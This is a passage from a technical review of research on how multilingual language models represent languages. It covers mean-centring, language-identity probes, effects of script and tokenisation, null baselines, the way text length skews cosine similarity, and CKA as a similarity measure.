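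### Why centring rules out most claims about typology

Even with perfect estimates of the means, centring removes average differences between languages that some researchers want to study. A typological feature such as verb-final order has one value for a whole language. A linear probe gives an embedding x the score w·x + b, so its average score for language l is w·μ_l + b. After centring, every μ_l is zero, so every language has the same average score, b. The probe cannot then separate verb-final languages from the others by their average scores, whether or not the model represents word order.

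Centring may remove information about syntax along with language identity. Xie and colleagues compared English with the other languages in Tatoeba, using a database of linguistic features. In the part of the embeddings that LSAR removes, similarity to English correlated with similarity in syntax at 0.64 to 0.75, depending on the model. In the part that LSAR keeps, the correlation was between −0.27 and 0.22.

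The low correlations in the remainder follow largely from the method. Once LSAR has removed L − 1 directions for L languages, all the languages have the same mean on the text used to find those directions. Their means can differ on the test sentences only if those sentences differ from that text. The high correlations don't establish that the removed part encodes syntax, because languages with syntax like English's also tend to share its alphabet and much of its vocabulary. Researchers can therefore centre the embeddings when testing whether translations have similar meanings in the model, but for a claim about typology they have to keep the means and control for script, tokens and family in other ways.

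### Language identity that survives removal

If every language has exactly the same mean, a linear probe can't identify languages better than by guessing. The usual training loss, logistic loss, is a convex function of the probe's scores, so the average loss over a language's texts is at least the loss at their mean. When all the means coincide, the best probe is therefore one that gives every text the same answer. If a linear probe still identifies languages after their means are subtracted, the means must still differ on the tested text.

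In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Punglia and colleagues estimated ten directions from the means of eleven languages, using competition mathematics problems and their translations. They then removed these directions from the embeddings of school-level problems. The accuracy of a probe trained before the removal fell from near-perfect to between 24% and 36% in three models at selected layers, but was still 95% in the fourth. A probe retrained after the removal identified the language more than 99.7% of the time in every setting.

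A researcher who used only the frozen probe would have concluded that most of the language information was gone. The drop in the probe's accuracy also wasn't specific to language. Removing ten high-variance directions, which Punglia and colleagues found without using language labels, reduced it substantially in the same three models. Removing ten random directions had no effect.

The retrained probe's success shows that the languages still had different means on the school-level problems, so the directions from competition problems didn't cover all the differences. The same kind of mismatch may help explain why Libovický and colleagues' two papers reported such different language-identification scores after centring.

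Languages can also remain distinguishable when their means coincide, because centring doesn't change the shape of each language's cloud of vectors. One cloud may be wider than another or stretched in a different direction, and a classifier with curved boundaries can use these differences to identify the language. Chang and colleagues found only small differences of this kind between languages in XLM-R, but small differences can add up over hundreds of dimensions.

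### Why measures of sharing disagree

If language identity can survive in unexpected directions, a measure that looks at only some directions can miss it. Holmström and colleagues compared four measures of how far ten languages share representations in their 21 models, all of which generate text. Two of the measures often disagree:

- GMM dominance fits one bell-shaped cloud to the tokens of each language and counts the tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own. It first reduces the vectors to their principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and keeps just enough of them to cover 98% of the variance.
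- Interlingual local overlap (ILO) keeps the full vectors and checks which other languages appear among each token's five nearest neighbours.

The table gives results for four models, with a score for how well each transfers to other languages after training on English tasks.

| Model | GMM dominance | ILO | Components kept | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.67 |
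| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.60 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1,702 | 0.55 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 3,477 | 0.41 |

XGLM's GMM dominance stays near zero, level with OPT's, although XGLM learned from text in 30 languages and OPT learned almost entirely from English. By ILO and by transfer, XGLM is much closer to the multilingual BLOOM. XGLM's GMM dominance is probably low because its vectors have no pair of dominant directions. In every model with high GMM dominance, two components covered 98% of the variance at the layer where the measure peaked (fourth column), although the vectors have between 1,024 and 5,120 dimensions.

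Holmström and colleagues then trained language probes on the two parts of the space separately. At the layers with high GMM dominance, a probe on the top components performed at chance (10% for ten languages), while a probe on the remaining components reached 96% to 99%. The languages had therefore merged only in the directions that the measure kept. They describe language identity as "relocated, not destroyed", but it may not have moved. Two directions unrelated to language may instead have grown until they were much larger than the rest. In either case, deleting the top components at these layers would remove almost no language identity.

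Mean-centring alone doesn't make a similarity score informative. CKA was computed after centring each language's vectors, but its scores ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73 across all 21 models. OPT-6.7B, which was trained mostly on English, scored 0.58, close to Qwen3-8B's 0.63. Holmström and colleagues attribute CKA's poor performance to anisotropy, but centring already removes any shared mean, so the cause must be something else.

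### Centring in vision-language models

The strongest recent evidence for centring comes from Zheng and colleagues, who estimated each language's mean from 2,085 image descriptions and tested it on 2,061 others. The cosine similarity of mismatched pairs was still only about 0.001, so the means also worked on descriptions not used to estimate them.

Centring also improved retrieval, which subtracting a mean doesn't guarantee. In Qwen3-VL, the share of descriptions correctly matched between English and Thai rose from 88.1% to 99.9%, and between English and Hindi from 88.6% to almost 100%. The test is easy in one respect, because the non-English descriptions are machine translations of the English ones. After centring, the cosine similarity between an English description and its translation still differed by language, at 0.76 for Spanish and 0.60 for Hindi.

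Removing the offset from vectors a researcher wants to compare is safer than changing it in a running model. After pushing InternVL3.5 towards English in its middle layers, Zheng and colleagues tried five strengths of the opposite push in the upper layers. None restored both the original language and the content. The strongest brought back Japanese in 91% of answers, but the answers mentioned fewer than 1% of the objects in the pictures.

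Zheng and colleagues' own method therefore keeps the language mean and weakens a part of the centred vector that the languages don't share, while partly protecting directions that respond to the image. This reduced mentions of objects that weren't in the picture by 7% to 14% in three models. In InternVL3.5, changes of the same size in random directions reduced them by at most 2.7%. So centred vectors still contain variation between languages that affects what the model writes.

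Punglia and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they weakened the language directions in Qwen2.5-7B while it solved mathematics problems. The most accurate setting raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share both correct and in that language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. Removing a single direction raised this last share from 62.6% to 64.2%, but that was the best result from 37 settings, so the gain may be partly luck.

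### How a second language changes English

Subtracting a mean can correct a difference between languages, but training on one language may also change how a model represents another. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested this with 40 models of 310 million parameters each that share a tokeniser, architecture and training recipe. Some were trained only on English, and the others on English and one of eight other languages.

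Mukherjee and colleagues used 3,000 common English words to align each bilingual model with an English-only one. Then they compared where 1,000 other English concepts, such as "wedding dress", fall along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. They adjusted each result by subtracting the average disagreement between English-only models that differ only in their random starting values.

Disagreement between the input embeddings was 0.014 above this baseline, but disagreement between the vectors inside the layers was 0.386 above it, with the largest differences in the middle layers. Unequal exposure to English doesn't explain this, because the median excess inside the layers was still 0.18 when both models had the same amount of English from different documents.

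The alignment affects this result less than it appears to. It rotates one model's vectors, which doesn't change a concept's position along a contrast if the contrast rotates too: for a rotation R, (Rx)·(Ru) = x·u. This explains why the result was 0.386 whether Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the rotation to the input embeddings or to the deeper vectors. A more flexible map gave 0.580, but they fitted it to the input embeddings. The study therefore shows that relations among English concepts differ between the models, but gives little evidence about whether a better alignment could remove the difference.

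The result also depends on the measure. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, disagreement exceeded the baseline by 0.015 for the deeper vectors and 0.029 for the input embeddings. If all of a model's English vectors had shifted together, we'd expect this combination of large changes in position and small changes in neighbours, and mean-centring would remove the shift. But the peak in the middle layers persisted when they measured positions relative to neutral English words, which should work much like centring. Each bilingual condition has only one training run, so the size of the effect for any one language is uncertain. Still, part of the difference probably lies in how English concepts relate to one another, and subtracting the English mean would leave that part unchanged.

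## What happens when only the script or only the tokeniser changes

Languages differ in script, tokens, ancestry and amount of training text all at once. Even Mathewson's word pairs in different scripts, from the translation model NLLB-200, came from different languages. A more direct test keeps the meaning fixed and changes only the script or only the tokeniser. If embeddings mostly follow surface form, this should change them far more than the additive model predicts.

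A language model receives token indices instead of letters, so rewriting a text in another alphabet gives its words different indices and may change where the tokeniser splits them. Retraining the tokeniser mainly changes the splits. Researchers can also renumber the tokens without changing the splits.

### Serbian in two alphabets

Serbian suits this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) took 30 short English sentences and added a paraphrase of each and an unrelated sentence. Google Translate produced Serbian versions in Cyrillic, and a program converted these into Latin letters.

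Karne ran the sentences through five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At three or four layers of each model, Karne used a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features to identify the features active at the last token. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between the sets of active features for two Serbian sentences.

| Pair of sentences | Same script | One Latin, one Cyrillic |
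|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 1 | 0.58 |
| Sentence and its paraphrase | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.31 | 0.28 |

If the sets are equal in size, 0.58 means the two versions of a sentence share 73% of their features. Unrelated sentences in different scripts share 44%, so the baseline matters a lot.

The overlap between unrelated sentences also shows that features don't mainly follow script. Unrelated sentences in Latin-script and Cyrillic Serbian had an overlap of 0.28, compared with only 0.19 for Latin-script Serbian and English, which share an alphabet. The overlap with English was about the same when the Serbian was in Cyrillic.

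The averages hide a large effect of model size:

| Parameters | Same sentence, two scripts | Paraphrase, one script | Paraphrase, two scripts | Unrelated, two scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 27 billion | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

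Karne's headline claim, that changing the script alters the features less than paraphrasing does, holds only for models with at least 4 billion parameters. At 1 billion the two had about the same effect, and in the smallest model changing the script had the larger effect.

The gap between the same sentence and unrelated ones grew from 0.08 to 0.44, and more than half of this growth came from falling overlap between unrelated sentences. On a scale where unrelated sentences score 0 and identical sets score 1, the same sentence in two scripts scores 0.14 in the smallest model and 0.56 in the largest. In the largest model, unrelated Serbian sentences overlapped as much across scripts as within one script. However, each model has its own autoencoder and choice of layers, which may explain some of the trend.

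The sample is small, with 30 sets of machine-translated sentences and one family of models. Karne also measured only which features were active, without testing whether the shared ones affect what the model writes.

### What the last token may hide

Karne read the features at the last token, which in an ordinary sentence is a full stop. The paper doesn't say whether these sentences end in one. It says the two versions share no tokens. Taken literally, that would rule out a shared full stop, but it may refer only to the words.

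If the sentences end in full stops, both versions have the same token at the position where Karne compared them, which would raise the overlap. The baseline accounts for most of this, because unrelated sentences would also end in a full stop. Any feature that a full stop always activates is already included in the 0.28, so the rise to 0.58 must come from the rest of the sentence. If some sentences were questions, the baseline would be slightly too low, because unrelated sentences, unlike two versions of the same sentence, could end in different marks.

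The baseline can't account for the fact that a full stop belongs to no alphabet. Features that respond to Cyrillic letters may be active on every word and inactive at the full stop. If so, the overlap at the words would be lower than 0.58, and the finding would apply to the information about the sentence that collects at its end, not to the model's embeddings in general. Karne chose the last token over an average of all tokens because it gave "more robust results", so the choice may also have favoured a high overlap. Repeating the comparison at the last token of the last word would settle the matter.

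Differences in length are less of a concern, because the two versions differ by only one or two tokens on average and this difference hardly correlates with the overlap (0.055).

### Why the Serbian and romanisation results can both hold

Verma and colleagues romanised text in languages such as Hindi, Russian and Korean, and found that the overlap between native and romanised units was mostly below 0.3. They kept only units that respond to few languages, while Karne counted every active feature, so the low overlap does not necessarily contradict the Serbian result.

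Andrylie and colleagues found 540 language-specific features for 15 languages in the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, or about two per language in each layer. The autoencoder for that model activates 32 features per token. If a change of script replaced both language-specific features and left the other 30 unchanged, the overlap would be 0 for the language-specific features and 30/34, or 0.88, for all active features. This is a rough calculation, but the measured overlap for Serbian is well below 0.88, so a change of script probably affects more than the language-specific features, even in the largest Gemma model.

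Familiarity is another likely reason. Serbian speakers use both alphabets every day, so the models have presumably read plenty of each. By contrast, even Verma and colleagues' larger models translated some of the romanised text badly. Romanising Chinese and Japanese also changes more than the script. Different characters can have the same spelling in Latin letters, so the text becomes more ambiguous, and its meaning is preserved less well than in the Serbian conversion. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* found that single-language models trained on romanised Chinese scored 2.1% below those trained on characters, and about two points lower still with a cruder romaniser. The losses for Japanese were slightly smaller.

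The two studies also used different models and measured different parts of them. Verma and colleagues studied Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion parameters and looked inside the feed-forward part of each layer, using every token. Karne studied Gemma 3 models and looked at a layer's whole vector at one token. In both studies, overlap tended to be higher in larger models.

Neither study varies these differences one at a time. A good next step would be to apply Verma and colleagues' selection rule to Serbian. If the language-specific units still changed with the alphabet, selection would explain most of the disagreement; otherwise, unfamiliar text would be the better explanation. Counting all active features for romanised Hindi would also test these two explanations.

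Gurgurov and colleagues provide evidence that a model can represent script partly apart from language. They computed the average difference between native and Latin script using only Hindi and Arabic. Adding this difference to the vectors of Llama 3.1 8B also switched most answers in languages such as Russian, Greek and Thai to Latin letters, so at least part of how the model represents Latin script is shared across many languages. The opposite shift occasionally pushed Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai script and French towards Arabic script, which suggests that the difference separates Latin from all other scripts.

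In the same model, the cosine similarity between the native and romanised versions of a sentence fell in the later layers, where the script of the output has to be determined. The apparent effect of script therefore depends on the layer. Karne's published figures are averages over early, middle and late layers, so they can't show whether Serbian follows the same pattern.

### Retraining the tokeniser

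Changing the script can't show whether an effect comes from new token indices or from splitting the text in different places. To study the splits, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models with about 1 billion parameters each for *Alignment without Transfer*. Sixteen were bilingual, pairing English with German, French, Arabic or Chinese, and the other 23 were single-language models for comparison.

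All the tokenisers had about 65,000 entries, but von Rad and colleagues trained them on 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. A tokeniser for 419 languages has few entries for each, so it splits sentences into more tokens. With the five-language tokeniser, the same number of tokens covered 20% to 48% more text, depending on the language.

In the retrieval test for alignment, a sentence counted as aligned if it and its translation had a higher cosine similarity with each other than either had with any other candidate. Tokenisers trained on fewer languages gave much higher alignment scores in layers 0 to 8 of the 16. In the later layers, alignment was high with every tokeniser. For English and German, the first layer at which 90% of sentences were aligned was layer 13 with the 419-language tokeniser and layers 12, 11 and 10 with the others. Alignment for Chinese, however, fell when the tokeniser went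 from five languages to two.

A better tokeniser also produces a better model, which could raise alignment by itself. Von Rad and colleagues therefore used 80 checkpoints to estimate how much a language's share of the vocabulary affects alignment when model quality is held constant. About three quarters of the effect remained.

The researchers suggest that a better tokeniser lets the model reach the relevant information earlier. When they applied the model's output step to its intermediate layers, the correct answers to factual questions appeared at earlier layers with the five-language tokeniser. Perhaps the model needs fewer layers to put words back together from their pieces. Shared tokens may also contribute, since a tokeniser with more vocabulary for a language can keep names whole. A baseline that matches sentences by counting shared tokens would show how much those tokens contribute.

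A low alignment score in an early layer may mean only that the tokeniser cut one of the languages into small pieces. A researcher who compares languages at a single layer could mistake this effect of tokenisation for a difference in what the model knows about them. Comparing the languages at every layer reduces the risk.

### Higher alignment without more transfer

One might expect better-aligned languages to help each other more. Von Rad and colleagues tested this by comparing each bilingual model with a single-language model that had read the same number of tokens in the language of the test:

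transfer = (L_mono − L_bi) / L_mono

L is the prediction error per byte of text, which is comparable across tokenisers because it doesn't depend on the number of tokens. A positive value means adding the other language helped. The table gives averages over the four pairs, after about 11 billion tokens in the test language.

| Languages the tokeniser was trained on | From English into the other language | From the other language into English |
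|---|---|---|
| 419 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
| 5 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

Transfer was slightly negative on average, and the tokeniser made no clear difference in either direction (p = 0.42 and p = 0.07). But the estimates for each tokeniser are uncertain by about half a percentage point, as large as the average transfer into the other languages, so the study rules out a large effect of the tokeniser but not a small one.

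"Transfer" also has a narrow meaning here. The test measures whether reading English helps a model predict French when it has already read billions of tokens of French. English may add little by then, and it uses some of the model's limited capacity. Researchers more often use the word for training a model on an English task and testing it in French. Alignment could matter for that kind of transfer even if it makes no difference to prediction error.

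Another result from the same models supports this caution. Von Rad and colleagues found the 100 neurons that mattered most for a fact in one language, switched them off, and measured how much the model's recall of the fact suffered in the other language. They subtracted the damage done by switching off neurons for other facts, then divided by the corresponding damage from switching off the second language's own neurons. A score of 1 means that the two sets do equal damage. The French score rose from 0.34 with the 419-language tokeniser to 0.56 with the two-language one, and the Arabic score rose from 0.10 to 0.33, while the Chinese score hardly changed. So the better tokenisers led some of the models to share more of their stored facts between languages. Between half and two thirds of this gain remained when models of equal quality were compared.

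French gained most from English, German was roughly neutral, and Arabic and Chinese did worse with English than without it. With all four tokenisers, the two pairs that share a script did better than the two that don't, so an unfair vocabulary doesn't explain the gap. These results can't show whether script does, because German and French are also related to English, unlike Arabic and Chinese, and two pairs in each group are too few to separate script from ancestry. Von Rad and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on earlier work to interpret the result. They also trained each configuration only once.

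### Renumbering the tokens

Researchers can change token indices without changing where the text is cut. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 small bilingual models, each on English and one of six other languages. They cut all the text with XLM-R's tokeniser, which has N entries. Then they replaced index x with x + N wherever a token occurred in the second language, unless it was on a list of tokens to share. Spanish *actor* and English *actor* can thus have the same index or different ones.

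They compared four lists: all tokens that occur in both languages, only those with similar meanings, only those with different meanings, and no tokens. For example, *actor* means the same in English and Spanish, but *pie* is the Spanish word for "foot". They sorted the tokens by comparing each one's average XLM-R embedding in the two languages, so the similarity in meaning is another model's estimate.

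The models were trained on English examples from XNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another, and then tested in the second language. Random guessing would give 33% accuracy.

| Second language | All shared | Similar meanings shared | Different meanings shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
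| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

Without shared indices, transfer nearly disappeared. Accuracy in English stayed between about 75% and 79%, so the models themselves hadn't become worse. The larger vocabularies and parameter counts of the models without sharing can't explain a loss confined to the second language.

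Arabic gives the fairest comparison between shared tokens with similar meanings and those with different meanings, because the two groups cover similar amounts of the Arabic test text (10% and 7%). Accuracy was 12 points higher with the similar-meaning tokens. Many of these are English words that occur in Arabic text, so a tenth of the tokens was enough to connect the languages. In Spanish, accuracy was just as high with the different-meaning tokens, but they made up 70% of the text, compared with 18% for the similar-meaning tokens.

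The collapse without shared tokens is hard to reconcile with earlier results. Pires and colleagues saw multilingual BERT transfer between languages with almost no tokens in common. Kallini and colleagues also cite experiments with BERT-style models in which removing the overlap made little difference. Their own models generate text and are small, with 85 million parameters besides the embeddings. The renumbering is also more drastic than a change of script, because it separates even digits and punctuation, which most pairs of languages share. I wouldn't conclude from the collapse that a large model needs shared tokens to connect two languages.

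### Similarity that comes from an index

Kallini and colleagues also looked at the embeddings in the middle layer of their models. For each language pair, they took the 500 tokens with the most similar meanings and the 500 with the least similar, and compared each token's average embedding in English with its average embedding in the other language.

When the two languages shared no token indices, tokens with similar meanings were still closer together than tokens with different meanings, by 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations. The models had therefore partly aligned the languages without shared tokens, which supports the view that meaning is shared. But the effect was much larger, at 1.3 to 2.5 standard deviations, when every token found in both languages had a shared index.

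When the languages shared only tokens with different meanings, those tokens were now closer than tokens with similar meanings in Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, by 1.0 to 1.6 standard deviations. In Spanish and German, the two groups were about equally close. A shared index can thus produce high similarity between words with different meanings six layers into the model. Anyone comparing embeddings across languages should therefore check how many tokens the two texts share, or leave those tokens out.

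Shared tokens are not necessarily harmful. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* found no sign of interference between languages in its multilingual models, although romanisation made the languages share more tokens. Kallini and colleagues recommend keeping this overlap.

### Giving translations the same index

Al Kautsar and Koto (2025), in *Parallel Tokenizers*, went further and gave translations a common index even when their spellings differ. They started with an English vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, about two thirds of them whole words, and translated those words into 13 languages with little training text, including Javanese, Hausa and Amharic. They gave each translation the index of the English word and filled the remaining places with tokens from a separate tokeniser for each language. On average, 61% of a language's tokens were aligned with the English ones.

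They trained one BERT-style model with these parallel tokenisers and another with a single ordinary tokeniser for all 13 languages.

| Measure | Ordinary tokeniser | Parallel tokenisers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 1.89 | 1.57 |
| Average F1 on four classification tasks, all training data | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| Average F1 on the same tasks, 1% of training data | 30.3 | 31.5 |
| Error in finding a sentence's translation | 83.6% | 74.1% |

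Retrieval improved in 66 of the 78 language pairs. Classification improved by about one point of F1, an accuracy score out of 100. When Al Kautsar and Koto left the test language out of the task's training data, the gains were 4.7 points on one emotion dataset, 3.4 on a hate-speech dataset and only 0.9 on a sentiment dataset, while F1 fell by 0.6 on another emotion dataset.

We can't credit these gains to the common indices alone, because the parallel tokenisers also cut words into fewer pieces. The model that used them had an extra embedding identifying each token's language, and Al Kautsar and Koto didn't test the model without it. They also trained that model with twice the learning rate of the other model. When they instead started both models from multilingual BERT, the retrieval error was 69.3% with parallel tokenisers and 72.2% with an ordinary one, and classification scores were about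 the same.

Shared indices also make the retrieval result weaker evidence of learning. If "eat" and its Hausa translation have the same index, they start from the same input embedding, apart from the language signal, so part of their similarity exists before training begins. A program with no neural network that matched sentences by counting common indices would also find some of the translations, so it is useful to compare the model with that program.

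### What each design can separate

| Experiment | What changes | What stays fixed | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karne | Indices and cuts | Language, wording, model | Whether the remaining difference comes from indices or cuts |
| Von Rad and colleagues | Mainly cuts | Languages, model size, vocabulary size | Whether script or ancestry causes the gap between pairs |
| Kallini and colleagues | Indices | Cuts and training text | Whether large models depend on shared tokens as much |
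| Al Kautsar and Koto | Indices, cuts, language signal, learning rate | Training text and type of model | Which of the changes produced the gains |

Of these designs, only Karne's changes the script while holding the language fixed, so it is the most direct test of whether embeddings follow script more than language. In larger Gemma models they don't, at least at the end of a sentence. The other three experiments show that tokenisation can still change how similar two languages look.

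Combining two of the designs would help separate the effect of the indices from the effect of the cuts. Because the Serbian alphabets correspond so closely, a researcher could train one model with a tokeniser that cuts Latin and Cyrillic words at the same places but gives the pieces different indices. A second model could use an ordinary tokeniser on the same text. If the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence were much more alike in the first model than in the second, uneven cuts would explain much of the remaining difference between the scripts. If they weren't, the separate indices would be the more likely cause.

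## What similarity scores show when there is no shared content

Most comparisons between languages are less controlled than experiments that change the alphabet or tokeniser. A researcher measures how similar a finished model's vectors for two languages are and reports the number. Sceptics object that such a score is "uninterpretable without a baseline", as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) puts it.

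### What each null model keeps and destroys

Researchers use several null models, and each one leaves some explanations open.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys | What can still explain a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched pairs | All the vectors, with their anisotropy and language offsets | The link between a sentence and its translation | Similar length, shared names and digits |
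| Shuffled translation pairs | The same, for scores computed on a whole set | The same link | The same properties |
| Pairs shuffled among sentences of similar length | The vectors and the match in length | The rest of the link | Shared names and digits |
| Random vectors | The number of items and dimensions | Everything the model computed from the text | Anisotropy, language offsets, and any effect of tokens or meaning |
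| Untrained model | The architecture, the tokeniser and the texts | Everything the model learned | Anything learned, including token frequencies and language identity |

Mismatched pairs can serve as a baseline for scores averaged over pairs, such as mean cosine. For CKA or retrieval accuracy, researchers instead shuffle the order of the sentences in one language and recompute the whole score. Mathewson built a null model of this kind by shuffling concept labels in NLLB-200.

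Shuffling the sentence pairs controls well for anisotropy and language offsets because it uses the same vectors. But a long sentence usually has a long translation, and the two versions often share names and digits. Shuffling breaks these links along with the link in meaning. A score above the shuffled value therefore shows that a sentence and its translation have something in common, which may be length or a name rather than meaning.

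Random vectors show what similarity score a measure gives for a certain number of items and dimensions when the vectors share no content. They are a poor baseline for raw cosine because, unlike embeddings, they have no anisotropy.

Comparing a trained model with an untrained one helps separate what the model has learned from what its input and design already provide. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used untrained models as a baseline when comparing three BERT models, one trained only on English, one only on French and one only on Chinese. They ran about 1,650 sentences of *The Little Prince* through the models in the three languages. Separately trained models have arbitrarily oriented vectors, so they fitted a rotation between each pair of languages on half the sentences and tested it on the rest. Matching sentences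 correlated more strongly in the trained models than in the untrained ones, by 0.054 in the first layer and 0.154 in the later middle layers. The models had never seen each other's languages, so this is good evidence that training on separate languages produces some common structure, though not very much. English and French were more similar to each other than to Chinese.

### How length changes the cosine

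In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar (2026) derive the effect of length on the cosine between two averaged embeddings from a simple model of token vectors:

h_i = μ + σε_i

Here μ is a vector common to all tokens, which produces the anisotropy. The noise ε_i has d independent entries, each with variance 1, and σ scales the noise.

1. Averaging n tokens leaves μ unchanged, but the noise partly cancels. Its squared length falls from about σ²d to about σ²d/n.
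2. In high dimensions, the noise in one text is nearly perpendicular to μ and to the noise in an unrelated text. The dot product of the two averages is therefore about ‖μ‖².
3. For texts of m and n tokens, the squared lengths of the averages are about ‖μ‖² + σ²d/m and ‖μ‖² + σ²d/n.
4. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

cos ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), with ρ = σ²d/‖μ‖²

The cosine rises with the length of either text. Mitra and Kumar tested the formula on random vectors with d = 4,096, ‖μ‖ = 10 and σ = 1, which makes ρ equal to 40.96. With these values, two unrelated sequences have a cosine of 1/1.41, or 0.71, if each is 100 tokens long, and 1/1.82, or 0.55, if each is 50 tokens long.

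These values overstate the effect in real models. The cosine of two single tokens (m = n = 1) is 1/(1 + ρ), which is only 0.02 here. But Mitra and Kumar note that the cosine of two random token vectors in a real model often exceeds 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to ρ = 1. The table compares the two cases.

| Tokens in the two texts | Cosine if ρ = 40.96 | Cosine if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.55 | 0.980 |
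| 50 and 100 | 0.62 | 0.985 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.71 | 0.990 |
| 100 and 333 | 0.79 | 0.994 |

With realistic anisotropy, doubling the length of both texts adds only 0.01 to their similarity. Mitra and Kumar write that the effect grows with anisotropy, but by their definition ρ shrinks as μ grows. The formula gives the largest effect when ρ is about equal to the number of tokens, which means the shared direction is fairly weak.

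An effect of 0.01 can still change the order of the languages in a comparison if they all score between 0.95 and 0.99. The formula assumes that noise is independent across tokens. But tokens in the same sentence share a topic and a language, so their differences from μ cancel less than independent noise would, and the real effect may be larger or smaller than the formula suggests.

Mean-centring removes the effect for unrelated texts, because without μ the expected dot product of their averages is about zero at any length. The effect remains for translations. If a sentence and its translation share a content vector c, the same derivation applies with c in place of μ. With ‖c‖ = 10 and the same noise, two translations of 100 tokens each would score 0.71, and two of 50 tokens each would score 0.55, even if both pairs match equally well in content. A language that a tokeniser cuts into more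 pieces could then seem better aligned with English because its averages contain less noise. This assumes that the extra tokens bring independent noise, which is doubtful for pieces of the same word. Comparing sentences of different lengths within each language would show how far the assumption holds.

### Whether length explains the findings about Python and English

Mitra and Kumar argue that length accounts for much of the evidence that models process other languages through English, and other programming languages through Python. For the programming languages, they took 164 problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They measured "Python proximity", how much more similar the other languages are to Python than to one another. To measure how much the solutions to each problem differed in length, they divided the smallest token count by the largest. In four code models,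 this ratio alone explained between 52% and 75% of the variation in Python proximity across problems.

In Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model, the length ratio between English sentences and their translations explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity for 442 English–French pairs and 33% for 428 English–German pairs.

The code result is strong, but it doesn't support the paper's explanation that Python's compact code inflates its similarity to other languages. By the paper's own formula, shorter texts have lower cosines. If a Python solution had 50 tokens and the Java and Go versions had 100 each, the synthetic values would give a cosine of 0.62 for Python and Java but 0.71 for Java and Go, so length alone would make Python an outlier.

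Their regression is more consistent with the formula than with their explanation. In CodeLlama-7B, the standardised coefficient of the length ratio is +0.86. Python solutions consistently have the fewest tokens, so a high ratio means that Python is nearly as long as the others. Python therefore looked most central on the problems where it was closest in length to the other languages, and correcting for length should, if anything, make it more central on average. A variable that explains differences between problems also need not explain why the average is high or low.

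The results for French and German are harder to interpret, because the formula depends on the lengths of the two texts, not just their ratio. Two sentences of 10 tokens have the same ratio as two sentences of 100 tokens, but a different expected cosine. In the synthetic experiment, one text always had 100 tokens and the other had 100 or more, so the formula gives a lower cosine as the ratio approaches 1. A French sentence that is much longer than its English counterpart may also be a loose translation, so part of the correlation may reflect content. A regression on 1/m + 1/n, with a separate measure of translation quality, would be a better test.

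Mitra and Kumar also mistakenly describe *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) as relying on averaged cosine. Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to a vector from an earlier layer to get next-token probabilities. They gave Llama 2 models prompts with one obvious answer, such as the Chinese word for "flower", and looked only at the last token. In the middle layers, the English word was more probable than the Chinese one until the Chinese word overtook it near the final layer. Their second measure, "token energy", is the average squared cosine between a single vector and the model's output vectors. Neither measure averages over the tokens of a text, so the length formula doesn't apply to their findings.

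Tokenisation may also affect those findings in another way. All the Chinese words in the study were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. When the task was only to repeat a word, the probability of the English word rose first in the other languages, but in Chinese the probability of the correct word rose alongside it or faster. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker where a language has tokens of its own. They describe the middle layers of Llama 2 as a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages, rather than as a translation of everything into English, because most of each vector there was unrelated to any output token.

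### CKA as a remedy

Mitra and Kumar recommend replacing averaged cosine with CKA. To compute its usual, linear form, researchers take the vectors of the same n items in two languages or models and subtract each set's mean. They then make a table K of the dot products between all pairs of items in one set and a table L for the other set:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

The score is the cosine between the two tables. Rotating all the vectors in a set, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not change the score.

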